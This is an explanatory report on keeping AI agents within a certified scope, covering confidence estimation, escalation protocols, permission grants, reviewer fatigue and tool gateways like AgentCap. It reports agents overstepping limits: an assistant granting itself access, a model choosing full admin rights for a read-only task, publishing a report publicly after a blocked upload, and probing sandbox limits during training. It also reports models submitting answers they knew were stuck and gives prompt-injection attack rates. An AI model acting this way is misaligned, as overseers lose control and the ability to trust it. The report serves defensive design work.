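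Researchers can sometimes get better information from the model's internals. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) describes probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal state as it reads the input to predict what it will do. A probe makes a prediction only when its confidence is high enough. On one set of questions, its predictions matched the model's behaviour close to 90% of the time. A company that rents its model through a supplier usually can't install such a probe, though the supplier could.

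### A second model

A second model can help if it is given the right instructions. Kaddour and colleagues got better-calibrated estimates when they told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of success, but the fix failed. The bug-hunting reviewer had given it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave out the new field. Bug-hunting reviews cost $0.52 each, and ordinary ones cost $0.23.

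The improvement varied by model. GPT lowered its estimates for good and bad work alike, which didn't improve its ranking of the work. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for work that failed, although with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that a task is within scope. When the three models predicted before the work whether the agent would succeed, they agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Because they all tended to overestimate success, relying on their agreement would have allowed most of the tasks that the agent failed.

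### Whether agents stop to ask

Recognising a problem is only useful if the agent acts on it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that current models comply with any request that doesn't trigger a firm prohibition, even when the request is ambiguous and they should ask a question. HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask when they should. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks contains three to five gaps, such as a missing threshold or two contradictory instructions. The agent can ask a simulated human about them, who answers only questions that concern a real gap.

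The table gives the results for database tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
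| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model asked about more than 37% of the gaps, and the best solved 9.4% of the tasks.

The models look worse on solved rate than in the other columns because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 61% chance of finding each of four gaps has only a 14% chance of finding all four. Still, these agents missed between about two-fifths and six-sevenths of the gaps in the database tasks, where a correct result was almost impossible without asking about them.

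The GPT models mostly failed by going ahead on wrong assumptions, while Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. An instruction to ask when unsure might help Claude, but it wouldn't help an agent that is wrongly confident. Training may help more. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for relevant questions and penalised irrelevant ones, it became better both at asking and at solving tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming, and vice versa.

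However, HiL-Bench is about missing information, while the invoice agent lacks skill. Even if a clerk told it the exchange rate, it might still book the credit the wrong way round.

Anthropic's data from actual use is a little more encouraging. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Other reasons included requesting missing credentials or access (12%) and getting approval (11%). Inability to do the work was not among the common reasons. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

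Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, trained a model to conduct first interviews with psychiatric patients. They then tested it on 256 simulated patients designed to make it fail. These were based on risks that included failing to stay within scope and letting a patient gradually erode boundaries by pushing the conversation a little further each time.

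They tracked the rates of unsafe treatments, missed warning signs and failures to refer an emergency to urgent care. None of these measures only whether the model recognises that a task is beyond its scope, but the referral rate comes closest. The original model failed to refer in 30.5% of cases and the trained one in 12.9%, most notably when a patient hid a crisis behind harmless complaints. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that a filter on the model's output can't catch an omission like this, because the model produces no harmful text. Similarly, a permission check can't detect that an agent lacks a skill.

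### Conformal prediction

An unreliable confidence score can still be useful if past cases show how far to trust it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for working this out. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. For example, a robot told to put the bowl in the microwave should ask which bowl if there are two on the counter.

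The method works as follows:

1. The researchers collect scenarios with known right answers (Ren and colleagues used 400) and record the model's confidence in the right answer each time.
2. They set a cut-off that the right answer reaches in the share of cases they want. For a basic 90% guarantee, 361 of the 400 right answers must reach it.
3. In a new scenario, the model proposes several next steps, the software adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence score.
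4. The software keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If exactly one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person.

An invoice agent with a cut-off of 0.15 might be 70% confident that it should deduct a credit and 20% confident that it should add the credit. Both options are above the cut-off, so the agent would ask which one to choose. If it were 97% confident in deducting the credit, only that option would be above the cut-off, and the agent would go ahead.

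The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence scores are badly calibrated, though the robot may then ask for help more often than necessary. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each sequence by the model's lowest confidence in a correct step. Their robots needed 10–24% less help than those using other methods.

Later work applies the same idea elsewhere. *CORA* (2026) uses it to cap how often a phone-operating agent takes harmful actions, and the user sets the cap. *ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) describes a system that translates instructions into formal logic. The system consults a second model when the first is uncertain, and asks a human only if more than one option is still acceptable to both models. It therefore doesn't ask a human when both models settle on the same wrong option.

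The guarantee is also an average, so it can hold even if the method gets every foreign credit note wrong, as long as those are rare. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises the broader objection that it is unclear how a guarantee about how often the options include the right answer relates to what a decision-maker needs. The company, for instance, cares more about an error on a €20,000 bill than one on a €50 bill, but the basic guarantee counts them equally.

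A more serious problem for recognising scope is that the guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. If the company calibrates the method on domestic bills, it has no guarantee for foreign ones. The agent may still be uncertain about a foreign bill and ask, but it may not.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) tested what happens when the source changes, by calibrating a related method on one dataset and using it on another where the model made more errors than the target allowed. The method missed its target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A monitor that received the correct answer to every case certified none of the 16, but this isn't a practical safeguard because a company that had the correct answers for all its bills wouldn't need the agent.

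Kotte also gives a lower limit on the share of cases an agent must withhold. If the agent gets a share μ of cases completely wrong and the target error rate is α, the limit is (μ − α)/(1 − α), however good its confidence scores are. An invoice agent that gets 5% of bills wrong would need to pass on at least 4% to meet a 1% target. In practice it would pass on more, because it can't tell exactly which bills it will get wrong.

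### When escalation pays

A company also has to decide how likely a failure must be to justify involving a person. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a rule for an agent that can hand its work to a stronger one. When the first agent has finished its answer but not yet submitted it, it should escalate if its probability of success is below q − γ/L. Here q is the probability that the stronger agent gets the task right, γ is the cost of escalating, and L is the loss from a wrong answer.

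If a clerk's review costs €15 and removes the risk entirely (q = 1), escalation is worth the cost when the chance of failure is above 15/L. That threshold is 3% for a possible loss of €500 and 0.075% for a possible loss of €20,000.

If the clerk gets 2% of such bills wrong, the thresholds rise to 5% and 2.075%. For a large bill, the threshold depends much more on the clerk's reliability than on the €15. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) argues that the right moment to ask may also depend on which other agents need the same person.

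A model's own estimate isn't nearly precise enough for the lower thresholds. The smallest average error in *Blind Spots* was 13 percentage points, more than four times the 3% threshold and over 170 times the 0.075% one. Shaikh reaches a similar conclusion from theory, because the extra loss from a poor escalation rule depends mainly on how well calibrated the estimates are. He recommends learning the estimates from records of past work instead of using the model's confidence unadjusted.

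Even error-free records can establish a low failure rate only if there are enough of them. To show with 95% confidence that a group of bills has a failure rate below 3%, the company needs 99 checked bills with no errors. For 0.075%, it needs about 4,000. Conformal prediction has a similar limit. With 400 calibration cases, it can't guarantee an error rate below about 0.25% unless it keeps every option, in which case the agent always asks.

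The company could instead base the decision on the agent's certificate and the size of the bill. If the certified failure rate is at most 1%, a €15 review may be worthwhile when the possible loss is above €1,500. If the rate is at most 0.1%, that threshold rises to €15,000. Under this rule, the agent doesn't have to judge itself. But the certified rate applies only to bills within the certified scope, so the company still needs a way to detect bills outside it.

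### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a larger company's agents handle 2,000 tasks a day, of which 1% are beyond scope. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the in-scope tasks.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond scope | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Within scope | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 117 | 1,883 | 2,000 |

Only 18 of the 117 flagged tasks, about 15%, are beyond scope. Reviewers may start to check less carefully when most of the tasks they receive are within scope.

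The detector could still be worth its cost. At €15 each, 117 reviews cost €1,755 a day, compared with €30,000 for reviewing everything. If a mistake costs €500 and reviewers catch every one, the 18 correct flags save enough to cover all the reviews as long as the agent would have got at least a fifth of those tasks wrong. The two tasks the detector misses each day add up to about 500 over 250 working days.

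Reducing false alarms improves the accuracy of the flags much more than catching the last few cases does. If a detector caught all 20 tasks beyond scope but wrongly flagged 5% of the others, about 17% of its flags would be correct. If it caught 18 but wrongly flagged only 1%, nearly half would be correct.

The assumed detector is also much better than the models' self-assessments. On the ranking measure that Kaddour and colleagues used, any detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would score at least 0.85, while the models' estimates before starting work scored at most 0.64. Those estimates predict failure, which isn't quite the same as detecting work beyond scope, but the gap is large. A company would do better to check the currency, supplier and purchase order first, because a program can do that with few false alarms, and to use a model's low estimate only as an additional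 reason to ask.

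## What should happen when a task is escalated

After a check flags the foreign bill, the company can pass the bill to someone qualified or give the agent more permissions and let it continue. Extra permissions help only if the agent is already capable of handling the bill.

### What a temporary grant can fix

A temporary grant is an extra permission that the company gives for one task and then withdraws. Suppose an agent with a tier 3 certificate for payments works in a reporting role, which lets it only read invoices. The accounts payable agent breaks down on the day a large bill falls due. The reporting agent has the skill to pay the bill, so a grant for that one payment solves the problem.

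By contrast, if a manager also lets the tier 2 agent with the foreign credit note release the payment, the agent will be no better at bookkeeping, and a mistake that a person might have caught before release will cost the company money.

The formula for effective permissions can keep these cases apart. If G is the set of permissions in the grant, the agent's permissions during the task become

E′ = (R ∪ G) ∩ Q ∩ D ∩ N

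The grant adds to what the role allows (R), but the limits set by the agent's tier (Q), the authority of whoever makes the grant (D) and the needs of the task (N) still apply. If managers could override Q, they would mostly do so for unusual tasks, where the tiers matter most.

An agent without a certificate for foreign credits may still handle them well. The company could reasonably let it try a small one if a clerk works out the right answer separately and compares the two, because the company is then relying on the clerk's competence rather than the agent's.

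A very narrow grant can also remove the need for competence. An agent with permission to change a supplier's account number must judge which number to trust, but one permitted only to replace one specified number with another, once, needs almost no judgment because whoever wrote the grant has already made that decision.

### Why an agent shouldn't approve its own grant

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, product developer Vivek Vuppala describes testing a company assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The agent skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself, although nobody had told it to.

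An agent that decides it needs a permission may be wrong about the task, and if it also approves the permission, there is no independent check on that error. Models tend to overestimate their chances of success, so an agent will probably approve too much. It may also grant itself broader access than the task needs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, it chose a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it.

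Vuppala proposes keeping the power to grant access in a separate service whose credential the agent never sees. The approval also has to come from a person. If the agent can press the "approve" button itself, a record of approval doesn't prove that a person agreed, so for riskier requests he recommends requiring evidence that an agent can't produce, such as a tap on a physical passkey.

### A protocol for escalation

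No published protocol seems to cover agents with certified tiers, but existing guidance and proposals supply most of the steps:

1. Stop in a safe state. The agent completes or reverses any half-made change and does nothing more on the task. This has to happen before anyone reviews it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the run only two and a half hours after that.
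2. Record what the agent has done and what it needs. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a request include the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the task. A saved copy of the unfinished work lets somebody else continue from the same point.
3. Choose a recipient with both competence and authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person or role that owns each decision before the agent starts work. Without an owner, nobody is accountable for the outcome.
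4. Decide within a time limit. If the first reviewer doesn't respond, AWS recommends passing the request to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. For a payment, the safe default is to leave it unpaid. Silence should never count as approval.
5. Transfer the task or issue the narrowest grant that will do. A grant should name the agent, the action and the resource, and should expire if unused. Just before it takes effect, the software checks that the approver still has the authority to make it.
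6. Resume or close the task. Someone else may have paid the bill in the meantime, so the agent checks before it continues. If a connection fails after a request has gone through, repeating the request should return the original result without creating a second payment. The software then withdraws any grant.
7. Log who decided, when and why. The log should include refusals, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

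### An invoice with changed bank details

Suppose a domestic supplier that the company has paid for years sends a bill for €8,000. The bill matches its purchase order, but its account number differs from the one on file for the supplier. The supplier may have changed banks, or a criminal may have forged the bill. The invoice agent is in tier 2, so it may prepare payments, but the company doesn't let agents in any tier decide on changes to bank details.

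The agent stops with the payment in draft and the supplier's record unchanged. In its request, it lists what it has done, gives both account numbers and asks whether the change is genuine. It attaches the original bill so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on its summary.

The workflow software sends the request to the employee responsible for supplier records. To keep duties separate, she shouldn't also release the payment. She phones the supplier on a number the company already had, since a forger could have put their own number on the bill.

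If the supplier confirms the change, she can update the record herself, or she can give the agent a single-use grant, valid for one hour, to replace the old number with the confirmed one. The grant leaves the agent nothing to decide, and a gate can compare the agent's action with it digit by digit. The agent checks that the record is correct and that the bill is still unpaid, then completes the draft. A second employee releases the payment.

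If the supplier denies the change, the employee should reject it and also rule out any payment to the new account. The agent still has an unpaid bill, and it might try to pay that account in some other way, for example by setting it up as a new supplier. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 about agents' requests for permission, recommends that permission systems distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. Anthropic describes a case where this would have mattered. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.

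If she is on holiday, the request goes to her deputy after a day. If nobody responds, the bill stays unpaid and the company may owe a late fee, which is a small cost compared with sending €8,000 to a criminal.

### Choosing a response

In this example, a person takes over one decision and the agent does the rest. Other tasks call for other responses.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
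| Refusal | Nobody should do the task, at least on the present information | The agent finds another route |
| Human takeover | The task needs judgment that the agent lacks | Delay, and a person who is out of practice |
| Approval | The agent has the skill but not the authority | The approver doesn't really check |
| Transfer to a higher-tier agent | Another agent has the right certificate | The second agent relies on the first one's mistakes |
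| Splitting the task | Only part of it exceeds the certified scope | Nobody checks that the parts fit together |

Of the possible responses to an escalation, approval is the easiest to misuse. When the agent lacks the skill for a task, checking its work takes the approver about as much care as doing the task, so taking over may be just as quick. Taking over may also be safer, because a person who starts from a plausible wrong answer may never consider the right one.

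A person can take over an escalated task only if they can still do the work, and being listed as a reviewer does not preserve that skill. Tomašev and colleagues point out that if agents do all the routine work, people see only the difficult cases and lose the experience they need to handle them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends reserving a share of decisions for people. The company's clerks would then continue to process some ordinary bills, even though the agent could do it more cheaply.

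Splitting the task would suit the foreign bill. The agent could read the supplier's name and the amounts, a clerk could decide how to treat the credit, and the agent could enter the result. Tomašev and colleagues recommend dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. They also warn that a harmful task can look harmless when it is split into pieces, so any approval limit should apply to the whole task.

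When the agent's failure is reversible, Tomašev and colleagues would let software reassign the task. If the task is critical and irreversible, they would stop it or send it to a person. They also foresee tasks being passed back and forth between barely qualified agents, and suggest waiting periods or rising fees to prevent this. A company could more simply send any task to a person after its second transfer.

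### Step-up authorisation

Software already has a standard response to a missing permission. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user with a permission token instead of the user's password. Each token covers certain "scopes", an OAuth term for permissions that has nothing to do with certified scope. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to tools and data, builds on OAuth. Its July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), describes a "step-up" flow, which could work as follows for a payment:

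1. The agent's software asks the payment server to release a payment, using a token that covers only preparing payments.
2. The server refuses with the error "insufficient_scope" and lists the scopes that the action needs.
3. The software requests a new token from the authorisation server, which issues tokens.
4. The user approves the request in a browser and the authorisation server issues the new token.
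5. The software tries the payment again. If it still fails after a few attempts, the software treats the refusal as permanent.

Most of this is recommended rather than required, and support for authorisation is itself optional. A client can also leave out the approval step that the flow depends on. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the programming tool Cursor reported having to log out completely and start again to approve a new scope, though this is only one bug report.

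Step-up lets an agent start with few permissions and request others as needed, which supports least privilege at first. But each new token covers every scope the software requested before as well as those the server now requires. The specification combines them so that the software doesn't lose permissions it needs for other work. The agent's permissions therefore accumulate, and an agent that needed ten exceptions in a day could end it with all ten. For a temporary grant, a separate token that covers only the newly required scopes and expires quickly would be safer.

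MCP's step-up flow also doesn't establish that a person is present when the agent acts. WorkOS, which sells login software, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted administrative access three hours earlier, so the token is sufficient and the deletion proceeds. Another OAuth standard, RFC 9470, lets a server require a fresh login, but MCP's flow only deals with scopes.

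Neither mechanism checks whether the agent is competent. A server could in principle return an error message stating that an action needs a tier 3 certificate for foreign credits. Lombardo (2025) proposed a broader error, "insufficient_authorization", which would let a server describe requirements that the token doesn't meet. A server might be able to use this error to specify a required tier, although the proposal was not designed for tiers and the draft was due to expire on 1 January 2026.

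### Transfers between agents

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* and Tomašev and colleagues both propose reducing permissions whenever one agent passes work to another. For example, an agent with access to a company's files might give another agent a token that only allows it to read one project folder. The second agent could add further restrictions before passing the token on, but could not remove any. An intruder who takes over the last agent therefore gains very little access.

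Letting an agent pass on only the permissions it holds works well when a capable agent hands out simple jobs, but escalation usually sends a job from a less capable agent to a more capable one. Suppose a tier 2 invoice agent can read bills and prepare payments. If it passes a bill to a tier 3 agent, it can pass on at most those two permissions, so the tier 3 agent still can't release the payment. The missing permission has to come from the manager who assigned the task or from a rule the company set in advance. Tomašev and colleagues describe a similar stopping point in long chains of agents, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything done further down the chain or halt and ask the human principal for new authority.

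If the tier 3 agent uses its own standing permissions whenever the tier 2 agent asks, it becomes a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority at the request of a less privileged party. Norman Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a company's billing file. A user without that permission told the compiler to put its output in the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the file.

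In accounts payable, a forged email might convince the tier 2 agent that a supplier has a new bank account. The tier 2 agent can't release a payment, but it can tell the tier 3 agent that the details are confirmed. The tier 3 agent has valid permissions and a request from the tier 2 agent, so it pays. Limiting the tier 3 agent to the manager's permissions wouldn't help, because the manager may release payments too. A narrower permission would help, such as one to pay this bill only to the account in the supplier's record.

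Being good at a task doesn't make an agent good at judging who else can do it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions an agent may pass on, and an outside check on the recipient. If agents have certified tiers, ordinary software could do this check by comparing the recipient's certificate with the task. Tomašev and colleagues also propose revoking permissions along the whole delegation chain if an agent starts to behave suspiciously. They haven't tested these ideas together in a working system.

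### Whether people catch mistakes when asked to approve

With the detector described earlier, a company whose agents handle 2,000 tasks a day gets 117 flags, which take 11.7 hours to review at six minutes each. One person reviewing for seven hours a day can finish 70, so the backlog grows by 47 a day and reaches 235 by the end of a five-day week. That person could also clear the queue by spending only three minutes on each flag, which would look like an improvement to a manager who tracks only the length of the queue.

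*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when flags exceed it, adding reviewers, slowing the agents down or pausing the less important ones. Reducing the detector's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% would help more, because it would leave reviewers about 38 flags a day, or under four hours of work.

Having enough time doesn't guarantee careful review. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the reflexive approval that worried Metere. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

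In a study that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands. Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped only six more.

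The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than most users. Anthropic was also arguing for its automatic check, which it was about to turn on by default. Still, people would have to do several times better on real work before their approval offered much protection.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found better results with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. They spent an average of 142 seconds in total on the 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

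In another group, a model handled routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unauthorised actions, but participants approved 46.1% of them. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome. Excluding that call, participants still approved about 40%. The actions had no real consequences, and the prompts didn't explain why the model had referred them. People might pay more attention to a flag that gives a reason, such as "foreign currency, no purchase order", though Yan didn't test this.

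These figures weaken the earlier case for reviewing every flag, which assumed that reviewers catch every mistake. Of the 117 daily flags, 18 are tasks beyond scope. Reviewers would stop about 10 of these if they did as well as the people in Yan's second group, and two or three if they did as well as Anthropic's testers.

One cause may be what users are shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and 31 involved requests that didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request might name a script without showing what it does. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans because they prefer another approach, so this doesn't prove that they spot more dangers,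 but they are evidently reading the plans.

Letting users write their own rules didn't solve the problem in Yan's study. A third group could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When asked under those rules to approve an unauthorised action, they did so 66.8% of the time. A company should settle as many cases as it can in advance, using "never" where appropriate, and keep approval for decisions that depend on the circumstances.

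*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compared ways of reducing the number of requests. Screening by risk was the only one claimed to combine low fatigue with high security, and the paper found no production system that used it. Anthropic's automatic check now looks fairly close to this approach.

For the requests that remain, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends getting the reviewer's own judgment before showing them the agent's recommendation. This would be easy for changed bank details. The reviewer phones the supplier and types in the account number they hear, without seeing the number on the bill. If the two numbers match, the software allows the change. A reviewer can't do this by reflex, and the company can tell whether they made the call.

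### The handover in automated driving

Automated driving has a more developed model of escalation. A car's self-driving feature has an operating domain, such as motorways in good weather, which is much like an agent's certified scope. When the car is about to leave that domain, it signals the person inside to take over. If they don't respond, the car must handle the situation safely, for instance by stopping.

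The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets out who is responsible. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on what the law of automated driving could teach about agents, explains that the "user-in-charge" is not criminally liable for how the car drives itself. Responsibility moves to the manufacturer or software developer. The Act calls the signal to take over a "transition demand" and gives the user a set period to respond. The user's immunity lasts until that period ends, and they then lose it even if they haven't taken control.

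This rule is sensible if the warning is clear and the period is long enough. Otherwise, it could punish someone for failing to deal with a danger they had no time to understand. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a similar problem with agents, in which an organisation includes a person who has little real control but takes the blame when something goes wrong.

A company can apply the same principle to escalated tasks. Responsibility should stay with whoever runs the agent until a reviewer has received the necessary information and had a reasonable time to respond. Interface likewise argues that an agent's prompt should shift responsibility to users only if they can intervene. An employee who gets 117 flags in a day but has time for only 70 can't intervene on all of them.

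The company also has more time to respond than a driver does. A car that requests a takeover is still moving, and even stopping can be dangerous on a motorway, so the driver may have only seconds. The invoice agent can usually leave a bill unpaid overnight, which gives reviewers hours. Agents that control machinery or defend a network may not have that long. They need a tested safe state that they can reach without help, and a company that can't provide one should keep a qualified person on duty whenever the agent is running.

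## Stopping an agent from acting beyond its certificate

Escalation works only if the agent stops. In the tests described earlier, agents often went ahead on wrong assumptions, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as approval. A company that wants to enforce its tiers therefore needs a gate that can block the agent's actions.

### What enforcement has to establish

Suppose the invoice agent's certificate covers preparing payments for domestic bills and nothing else. For that limit to hold, four things have to be true:

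1. The running agent is the one the assessor tested. If the supplier has replaced the model, the certificate describes a different agent.
2. Every consequential action passes through a gate. Security engineers call this complete mediation, and one forgotten login to the bank is enough to defeat it.
3. The gate uses the agent's current authority. If the company suspends the certificate on Monday, a payment approved the previous Friday shouldn't go out on Tuesday.
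4. Helper agents gain nothing extra. If the invoice agent can call on another agent, it shouldn't get a payment released that it couldn't release itself.

A failure in any one of these can make the other three ineffective. For example, a gateway that checks every payment is of little use if it relies on last week's list of certificates.

The common standards for connecting agents don't meet these conditions on their own. Zhu and Cai conclude that MCP and Agent2Agent, a standard for passing tasks between agents, make systems easier to connect but don't ensure trustworthy delegation.

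### Where to put the check

A company can try to keep an agent within its certified scope by instructing it, using a model trained to stay within limits, placing a gateway between the agent and its tools, or having the resource reject out-of-scope requests.

| Layer | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Misunderstandings about what the principal wants | Anything the model does despite them |
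| Training | Habits of overreach that appear across many tasks | New situations, and habits that training has strengthened |
| Tool gateway | Forbidden calls made through it, whatever the model's reasons | Actions by another route |
| Check at the resource | Forbidden changes to that resource by any route | Changes to resources that don't have the check |

Instructions are worth including because they are easy to write, and they made a large difference in AISI's tests of Astra. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and the model may be the part that has gone wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a language model with the role of research analyst. The model may still be able to compose a valid order to buy shares, and if it has a working broker connection, the role description won't stop the order.

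Training can reduce or increase overreach. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training then reinforced this behaviour. A company that rents its model usually cannot observe the model's training.

A tool gateway compares each proposed call with the rules and blocks any that doesn't match, whether the agent made a mistake or was deceived by a forged email. This check doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour, but it can't block calls that bypass the gateway. If the invoice agent can run its own programs on a computer with internet access, one of those programs might contact the bank directly.

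A check at the resource covers that case, because the bank refuses the payment no matter how the request arrives. But the resource's owner has to cooperate. The company can change its own accounting system and can ask its bank to require a second approval for large payments, but it can't add a check to a supplier's website.

A gateway works best together with instructions and training. If the gateway holds the bank credentials and the agent never sees them, the bank will reject requests that bypass the gateway. Instructions and training then reduce how often the gateway has to refuse a request and interrupt the work.

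### AgentCap: a permission token for each action

In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) built a gateway that requires a fresh permission token for every tool call. They designed it mainly to defend against planted instructions, such as a line in a document that tells the agent to send money to an attacker. Because the gateway treats every action the model proposes as untrusted, it should work equally well when the agent overreaches without any attacker.

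A call goes through these steps:

1. The agent proposes an action and declares its purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. A policy engine checks seven conditions. The agent must not be in isolation, and its trust score must be high enough. The action must be in the company's catalogue, and the policy must allow it for the declared purpose. Sensitive details must come from a trusted source. The agent must already hold tokens for any earlier steps the action depends on, and the new token must not complete a forbidden combination.
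3. If all seven hold, the engine signs a token that names the agent, session, action, resource and purpose, along with an expiry time and a number of uses.
4. The gateway checks the token against the actual call and forwards the call to the tool.

In the sample policy for a bank, an agent must check the balance before it can send money. The token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

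The declared purpose adds little security by itself, since the model supplies it and a hijacked agent can claim to be paying a bill. Checking where information came from adds more. The company marks some information as trusted, such as the user's request and certain fields in its own records, and marks free text from outside as untrusted. If a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, the engine does not issue a token. The €8,000 bill with changed bank details is the only place the new account number appears, so the payment would fail even if the agent treated the number as genuine.

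The same check could enforce part of a certified scope without any new mechanism, though Suresh and Gao did not test this use. Suppose the company requires the amount of each payment to appear in a trusted purchase order. An ordinary domestic bill would pass. The foreign bill would fail because it has no purchase order, and a bill €40 above its order would fail before the agent started interpreting contracts.

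#### The trust score

AgentCap keeps a trust score t between 0 and 1 for each agent. A normal outcome raises the score slightly, to t + 0.01(1 − t). An anomaly, such as a refused request, multiplies it by 0.7. The score starts at 0.8, so three anomalies in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.392 and then 0.274. With the default settings, the second anomaly removes the agent's right to change anything, and the third puts the agent in isolation.

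The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, which is also the starting score. A single refusal therefore stops a new agent from sending money until it has had 79 normal outcomes. If looking up a balance counts as a normal outcome, the agent could presumably regain permission by doing that 79 times.

A trust score falls when an agent breaks rules or someone labels a result anomalous, so it doesn't measure capability as a tier does. An agent that books every credit as a debt could keep a high score until someone noticed. A company could add a minimum capability tier to the policy as an eighth condition, alongside the trust threshold. It would also need to tie each token to a certified version of the agent, because AgentCap's tokens identify the agent but not its model or harness.

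#### Helper agents

When one AgentCap agent passes work to another, it can also pass on a new token based on its own. As in the delegation schemes described earlier, the new token can restrict the permission but not extend it. It must also allow fewer further handovers, so every chain eventually ends. Before accepting a call, the gateway checks each link in the chain back to the token that the policy engine issued. Agents may exchange messages freely, but a message gives the recipient no new permissions.

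This rule compares each helper's token with its parent's. A company should also have all the helpers draw on one shared allowance. Otherwise, an agent permitted to make one payment could give that permission to three helpers, and the company might pay three times.

#### Test results

Suresh and Gao tested the gateway on two collections of simulated tasks with planted instructions. AgentDojo has 949 attacked cases in banking, travel, messaging and office work, and InjecAgent has 1,054. They ran each model with and without AgentCap.

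| Test and model | Successful attacks: without | Successful attacks: with | User's task completed under attack: without | User's task completed under attack: with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 73.6% | 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 75.7% | 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 74.1% | 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 73.0% | 65.4% |

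These are large reductions, and on AgentDojo they came with little loss of useful work. The loss was larger on InjecAgent, where GPT-4o completed about 12 percentage points fewer tasks. Progent, another gateway, has a model write the rules for each task. With GPT-4o it completed only 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, because the rules often didn't cover legitimate calls and so blocked them.

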